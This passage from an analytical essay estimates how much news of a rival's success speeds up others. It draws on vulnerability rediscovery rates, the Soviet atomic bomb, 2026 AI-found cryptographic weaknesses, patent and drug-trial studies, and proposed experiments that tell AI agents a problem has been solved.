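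RAND's data also fit a higher figure. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws they used became public. If flaws became public at a steady rate, about 13.5% would do so each year, close to the low end of the other study. The rediscovery rate is probably lower, because some flaws become public without anyone else having discovered them independently.

For a steady rediscovery rate of r per year, the chance that someone else finds a secret within t years is

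1 − e^(−rt)

and the average wait is 1/r years. A 5.7% chance in the first year corresponds to an r of 0.059, and a 20% chance to an r of 0.22.

The same rate gives the expected speed-up from an announcement. Suppose a rival that hears the news needs m years to build the result, and that the secret would otherwise come out after T years. The announcement saves nothing if the rival was going to finish within m years anyway. On average it saves

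e^(−rm) × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

years. The table assumes that the rival needs six months after hearing the news and that the secret would otherwise last two years. Its bottom row is an invented crowded field in which the average wait is only six months.

| Chance of rediscovery in one year | Chance in five years | Average wait | Expected speed-up in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 17 years | 22 |
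| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high end) | 67% | 4.5 years | 17 |
| 86% (crowded field) | almost 100% | 6 months | 2 |

The two studies imply nearly the same speed-up, even though one rate is almost four times the other. At either rate, a rival would probably still lack the result when the secret came out two years later, so an announcement would save it most of those two years. The speed-up is small only if rivals are likely to finish within months. Several companies matched o1 that quickly, but they had heard about it, so their lags don't show that they would have been as quick without the news.

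The formula also assumes that every secret is equally easy to find. If half of all flaws have an r of 0.5 and half an r of 0.05, outsiders find 22% in the first year. After five years they would have found 57%, compared with 71% if the first-year rate had continued, because they find the easy flaws early and the hard ones remain. So a discovery that has already stayed secret for several years is likely to be one of the hard ones.

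Both studies came out long before AI models could find flaws in bulk. If many people now search with the same few models, they will probably find the same flaws more often, and the rates from 2017 would be too low for today.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union got the design for an atomic bomb at almost the same time as the news that one worked. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, had given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before anybody had tested one, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of that design.

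Estimates of how much time the spies saved are fairly close together. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb, a saving of roughly one and a half to three years. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951, which supports this range, although by then they had learned from building the copy.

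These figures don't include the time saved by the demonstration at Hiroshima. Holloway's estimate assumes no spying but still includes Hiroshima, and nobody has a comparably firm date for a Soviet bomb without either. Stalin's government already had a small bomb project and knew about the American one, so the news from Hiroshima can't have been its first sign that a bomb might be possible. But the project became a higher priority, and on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee with sweeping powers to build the bomb. It seems his government had believed in the idea but hadn't been fully convinced it was worth the expense, and the same may have been true of DeepMind before GPT-3.

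The United States also published an official account of its project, the Smyth Report, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The report left out the bomb's design but described several working methods of making its fuel. So within two weeks of the bombing, the Soviet Union had learned that the bomb worked and that these methods had succeeded, in addition to what the spies had supplied.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

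### The cryptographic findings of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the weaknesses and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

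If two companies found the same weakness within months of each other, while both were keeping quiet, the rediscovery rate among leading AI companies would have to be far above anything in the 2017 studies. But the statement doesn't say that they did. Their work also may not have been strictly independent. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a very common cipher. Any rival that read it learned that current models could do this kind of work. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made its discoveries before or after that publication.

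The secret lasted for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing it privately since the summer. At least three companies, including Google, told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. By late November the secret was coming out. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes about ten days of rumours that made disaster seem imminent.

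The NSA asked the companies to pause this research. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to a Reuters report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser thinks slowing research is a mistake. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". She has a stake in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of public-key cryptography supports her argument, since an undergraduate arrived at GCHQ's secret on his own in under five years.

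Still, a secret can be useful without lasting forever. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption without these weaknesses by the middle of 2027, about seven months after the statement. The chance that someone else finds a given weakness in that time is 3% at RAND's rate, 12% at the higher rate from the other study, and 69% in the crowded field. Goldwasser's argument is strong if AI cryptography resembles the crowded field, but much weaker if it resembles the software flaws of 2017. Most of the internet will take longer to switch than two rich companies, so the chance that someone else finds a weakness before everyone else has switched is higher than these figures.

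The pause reduces the number of people searching, but only at companies that obey the NSA. The statement encourages everyone else to search by revealing that there is something to find. It also narrows the search by revealing that the weaknesses are mathematical, that AI models found them, and that they don't affect the new standards meant to replace RSA, the Diffie–Hellman exchange and other methods. If the statement doubled a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, the chance of rediscovery within seven months would rise from 12% to 23%. The companies and the government accepted some increase in risk because they couldn't persuade others to replace their encryption without giving a reason.

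VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the work. China would then learn the method as well as the fact that it works, as Soviet intelligence did from Fuchs, so a low rediscovery rate would offer no protection.

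## Studies comparing researchers who could and could not see rivals' results

Secret discoveries show how long researchers take when nobody announces the result, but not how much sooner the same researchers would have finished with an announcement. To measure that, economists look for events that changed what some researchers could see of others' work but did not affect similar researchers. They then usually use difference-in-differences, a version of Holland's second approach, which estimates an average effect by comparing groups.

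Suppose a new law makes results in chemistry public sooner but changes nothing in physics.

| Average months to match a rival's result | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| Physicists | 28 | 25 | −3 |

Chemists became 8 months faster, but physicists became 3 months faster without the law, perhaps because everyone's computers improved. Subtracting the physicists' change from the chemists' leaves 5 months as the estimated effect of the law. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, though they can start at different levels. If chemists would have become 6 months faster anyway, the law saved them only 2. Economists can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the law, but not whether they would have continued to.

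### Patents that became public sooner

The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. A change in the law made it publish most applications filed from 29 November 2000 onwards after 18 months. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2022), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied 316,563 US applications from around that time. Each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The twins served as the comparison group because the European office published applications after 18 months both before and after the US change.

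After the law took effect, later patents cited the US patents 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first few citations came 25–29% sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors duplicated less of each other's work.

These figures are hard to convert into months saved. The law brought publication forward by about two years according to the original estimate, though Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) later put it at about a year and a half. Faster citations don't necessarily mean faster inventions. Inventors can't cite a secret application, so someone who would have filed on the same day with or without the law may simply have had one more patent to cite. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that the same law shortened delays in licensing biomedical inventions by about 10 months. But a company that buys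 a licence wants the method and the right to use it, not just the news that an invention works.

The law didn't isolate the news that a rival had succeeded either. A US patent must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so publication also reveals how to make it.

One part of Hegde and colleagues' economic model does depend mainly on the news. In the model, an inventor who can't see pending applications pays to develop an idea before learning whether someone else has already filed it. If 10% of ideas are duplicates and development costs 100, the inventor wastes 10 on average. Early publication avoids that waste because the inventor learns of the earlier filing and stops. In the bandit model, a lab that expects little from second place also stops after the news. An average across all inventors therefore mixes projects that the news helped with projects that it ended.

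The comparison probably understates the effect of publication, because American inventors could already read the European twins. The effects were larger when Hegde and colleagues used twins filed in Japan, where the patent office publishes in Japanese. A result's effect seems to depend on whether people notice it, as well as on whether it is public. This fits the weeks in 2020 when hardly anyone outside the field had noticed the GPT-3 paper.

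### Scientists and inventors cut off by war

The First World War, by contrast, cut scientists off from results they had been used to seeing. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the disruption using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926, and in the early 1920s the journal still took about 100 days.

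American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from enemy countries, while American biologists had relied on research done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

The war disrupted science in many other ways, but Iaria and colleagues could rule out some of these as explanations. The result held when they left out chemists, who did the most work on weapons. Scientists also kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers about as often as before, so if they left out newer ones, it was probably because they hadn't seen them rather than out of patriotism.

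This study also doesn't separate the effect of knowing about a result from the effect of knowing the methods behind it, and the methods may account for most of the difference. A letter sent through a neutral country could carry news of an important result, but the experimental details were in the journal. A fall in the number of papers doesn't show how much later the Americans reached any particular result.

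In the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, then lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. Because these orders ended together, secrecy delayed applications from 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but hardly delayed those from 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares the gap in later citations between secret and open patents filed in 1945 with the same gap for 1940. Comparing secret patents with open ones alone would not have isolated the effect of secrecy, because the office had picked out important inventions.

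Among firms outside the government's main wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any citations than those from 1940. The difference appeared mostly in inventions that came three or four years after the original, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have caused a "lost generation" of follow-up inventions without permanently preventing others from building on the ideas.

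Gross found no such effect for contractors inside the programme, possibly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. The orders did keep the inventions from the public, since new words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books only from 1945.

The orders withheld even more than the war had withheld from biochemists. They hid the news and the method, suspended the inventor's patent rights, and could stop a company from selling the product. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appear in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. The 15% therefore combines all these effects, and the data can't separate them.

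### News of a rival's failure

Drug companies usually announce when they drop a project, but they may publish the detailed results years later or never, so rivals often learn that a project has ended without seeing much of the data. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 drug projects that entered phase II trials, normally the first real test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. He measured whether a company became more likely to drop its own project in the two quarters after a rival's failure, compared with projects of the same age and for the same disease that had no such recent news.

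| The rival's failed drug | Rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | more than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no detectable change |

In 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced that a cancer drug had failed. Bristol-Myers then stopped three trials of a drug that worked in the same way, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

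Most companies continued their projects even after the most relevant bad news. An average project had a 1.2% chance of ending in any quarter, so doubling that rate for two quarters means about one extra project in 40 stopped.

The last row of the table separates the effect of learning from the effect of competition. When a drug with a different mechanism fails, the remaining companies have one fewer rival but learn little about their own approach. Such failures made no difference on average, so what companies learned about the technology mattered more to them than the change in competition. The middle row suggests that news has much less effect when the application is different. If the same is true in AI, a model that reasons well about mathematics would have less influence on a rival working on, say, robots.

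Of the studies that rely on natural events, Krieger's comes closest to isolating the effect of the news itself, although some companies also gave a reason for stopping. But Krieger studied news of failure, and news of success may not have an equal and opposite effect. A company can cancel a trial within days, while matching a success takes months or years. In the bandit model, a success also settles whether the approach works, whereas one rival's failure only makes the others somewhat less hopeful.

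In the same industry, a US law let companies see detailed outcomes from each other's trials, according to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024). Before the law, they could see little more than starts and stops. If companies reacted more strongly to each other's trials after the law, the increase would be the effect of the added detail.

### Seeing the scores but not the code

An experiment can vary the method that people see while everyone gets the same news. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran one as a two-week contest among 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists. The task was to write a program that labels gene sequences quickly and accurately. They divided the participants at random into groups, and everyone could see the scores of the others in their group. In one group, people could also open and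 reuse each other's code during the contest. (A third group could do so only in the second week.)

| | Scores only | Scores and code |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 245 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 99 |
| Average hours worked, by their own account | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Best final score, on a 100-point scale | 71 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 11 |

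The group that could see the code did less work and produced the best program, although its median score was slightly lower. Both groups knew their rivals' scores, so the comparison isolates the value of knowing how rivals achieved them.

However, each set of rules had only one group, so a single brilliant programmer could explain the difference in the best score. The incentives also differed, since half the prize money in the open group went to people whose code others had reused. The open group tried fewer approaches, 19 compared with 27, which seems to fit the model of Banerjee and colleagues, in which sharing partial progress leads everyone to work on the same step. But the open group also submitted less than a third as many programs, which could explain the smaller number of approaches just as well.

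With a small change, the contest could test the demonstration effect. The organisers could tell a new group that somebody has already scored 100, keep the code hidden, and compare this group with one that sees only its own members' scores. If the group that was told did better, the news alone would be the reason.

### Why laboratories are hard to compare

Difference-in-differences needs an unaffected group, but every serious AI lab hears of a public release on the same day. Even if some didn't, there would be very few labs to compare. Suppose three labs heard the news and three didn't, and all three that heard it sped up more than any of the others. That pattern would occur by chance one time in 20, or one time in six with only two labs in each group.

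Labs that already had the result might serve as the unaffected group, because the news can't help them reach it sooner. But the release could still change their budgets and launch dates, and outsiders seldom know which labs had it.

Rumours cause a different error by making the effect look too small. If the chemists in the first example had heard about the results early and gained 2 of their 5 months before the law took effect, the estimated effect of the law would be only 3 months. Krieger notes that leaks would likewise make his estimates too small. He also checked the three quarters before each announcement and found no sign that companies were already reacting. A similar check for o1 would have to start before the leaks of November 2023.

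### Topics, forecasts and sealed records

There are far more research topics than laboratories, and a demonstration matters much more to some topics than to others. An economist could compare work on reinforcement learning for reasoning after o1 with work on topics that had been growing at the same pace but were unrelated to o1. This would require dated papers sorted by topic, such as the conference submissions that Huang used, or better still, records of how many people and chips each lab assigned to each topic.

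The main weakness of this method is that researchers who take up the new topic have to leave another. Suppose papers on reasoning rise from 100 to 250 a quarter, while papers on a comparison topic rise from 100 to 130. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimate of 120 extra papers due to the news. But if 30 of the reasoning papers came from people who would otherwise have written about the comparison topic, that topic would have reached 160 without the news, and the true effect is 90. Even a correct count would measure the change in effort, not the number of months saved.

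Forecasts come closer to showing when a rival would have reached a milestone without the release. A trusted outsider could ask the rival's staff for their expected dates shortly before the release and again just after it. Suppose they first expect a milestone to take 20 months, revise that to 14 after the news, and finish in 10. The revision from 20 to 14 shows how much they think the news helped. The 10-month gap between the first forecast and the outcome is harder to interpret, because the first forecast may have been too pessimistic. If the staff also reached milestones unrelated to the release 6 months earlier than forecast, the remaining 4 months are a better estimate of the speed-up.

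Such a comparison needs dated forecasts for many milestones, from people who have heard no rumours. These are hard to collect because nobody knows in advance which result a competitor will demonstrate, and a very specific question could reveal the idea. A question about an exam score would be safer than one about a training method.

Sealed research logs would let examiners use records instead of relying on people's memories. Each month, a lab would record its projects, with their staff, chips, test results and planned dates. It would keep the file secret but publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. Two years later, an examiner could open the files and see what each lab had achieved before a rival's release. The logs would provide evidence similar to the deposit dates that Hill and Stein used for proteins, but the monthly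 results would also show how fast a project was moving before and after the rival's release.

Laboratories have little reason to take part, though, and could cheat if they did. A company could seal several versions of its plans and later reveal the most flattering one, unless it had to file exactly one a month with a single trustee. Even honest logs would show only where a project was heading, not whether managers would have cancelled it the following month if the news hadn't come.

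### Telling AI agents that a problem has been solved

AI agents can run the same project hundreds of times, with and without the news. An experimenter would choose solved problems whose solutions the agents have never seen, cut the agents off from the internet, and randomly give each run one of several instructions.

| What the instructions add | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing about whether anyone has solved the problem | the starting point for comparison |
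| Someone has solved it | the demonstration effect |
| Someone has solved it, with a one-line hint | the value of a small clue about the method |

The agents must be free to give up, because in the bandit model certainty helps by keeping them from quitting. Suppose agents on the right track have a 10% chance of success per hour. If those without the news give up after 8.5 hours, about 57% would succeed. If those who know a solution exists work for a full 24 hours, 91% would. If the experimenter made every agent work for 24 hours, both groups would reach 91%, and the news would wrongly appear to have no effect.

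No published trial seems to vary only whether the agent knows that someone has solved the problem. The closest instruction appears in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), which studies whether language models can recognise mathematical problems that have no answer. One version of its instructions adds a sentence saying that the problem is very likely unsolvable. A trial of the demonstration effect would need a sentence saying the opposite.

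Several recent experiments have instead measured how much clues about the method help. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested language models on puzzles written by people, with and without the puzzle-setters' hints. Removing the hints lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from 55% to 45% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 50% to 35%. Scores on a comparison group of puzzles that never had hints changed by less than two points between runs. Subtracting those changes leaves losses of about 12 and 14.5 points. The test used only about 40 hinted puzzles, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 10-point fall amounts to about four puzzles.

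*Hint Tuning* (2026) found that a few steps from a worked solution let a model solve an additional 23–33% of problems. The important steps tended to come early and set the direction of the solution. This complicates a trial of the demonstration effect, because a careless description of a success could easily reveal the direction as well as the fact that success is possible.

Small differences in wording could also have a larger effect than the news itself. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) put the same underlying logic problem into different biological settings. Claude Opus 5 found the best answer in 13 of 48 attempts in one setting and 38 of 48 in another. A trial would therefore need many problems and several ways of phrasing the news. It would also need about 1,100 runs per group to reliably detect a rise in success from 20% to 25%.

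A subtler flaw is that agents in the first group may guess that somebody has already solved the problem, since people rarely set test problems that have no solution. Mixing in problems that are still open would make this guess less reliable.

The results would also be about agents, not companies, which have to approve funding for their research. A thousand runs of one model would be closer to repeated attempts by one laboratory than to the work of a thousand laboratories. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that what a model can discover depends on its training data, particularly the facts that appear there only once. If so, experimenters would have to repeat the trial with models trained on different data.

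### Models that have not read the answer

A trial is worthless if the agent remembers the solution. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how misleading memory can be. It tested a language model on five cases, three from the history of science and two invented. For each case, the model had to choose which of two rival theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. It chose correctly 87% of the time when the cases had their real names, but only 48% of the time when the names were disguised, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

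One precaution is to use only problems that people solved after the model's training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research from papers published before and after their training data ended, and the agents did worse on the later papers. Memory probably explains part of that gap, though the later papers may have been harder. Agents don't depend on memory alone, or they couldn't have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

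An agent may know about later papers even if it can't search them. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which tests AI-generated research ideas, let its agents search only papers from before 2026. It also gave five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what was in them. It warns that the models may still have known some of the later work from training.

Another kind of test estimates how close an idea already was to being discovered. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) collects 17,000 examples in which a model is given the earlier papers that a new paper built on and has to predict the new paper's main insight. If models could often predict a breakthrough this way, rivals were perhaps close to it too. But the model's task is easier than the rivals' was, because they first had to pick those few papers out of thousands, and that choice may have been the hardest part of the discovery.

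The cleanest solution is a model trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on writing up to that year. Its developers tested it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether later knowledge had leaked in. These tests don't measure whether the model can make discoveries, and published cases of such a model rediscovering a later result are hard to find.

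A model like this would be well suited to testing the demonstration effect. In 1913 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915. An experimenter could ask the model to explain the orbit and, in half of the runs, also tell it that a physicist has recently succeeded. But much less text existed in 1913 than now, so the model might be too weak to find the explanation even with the news.
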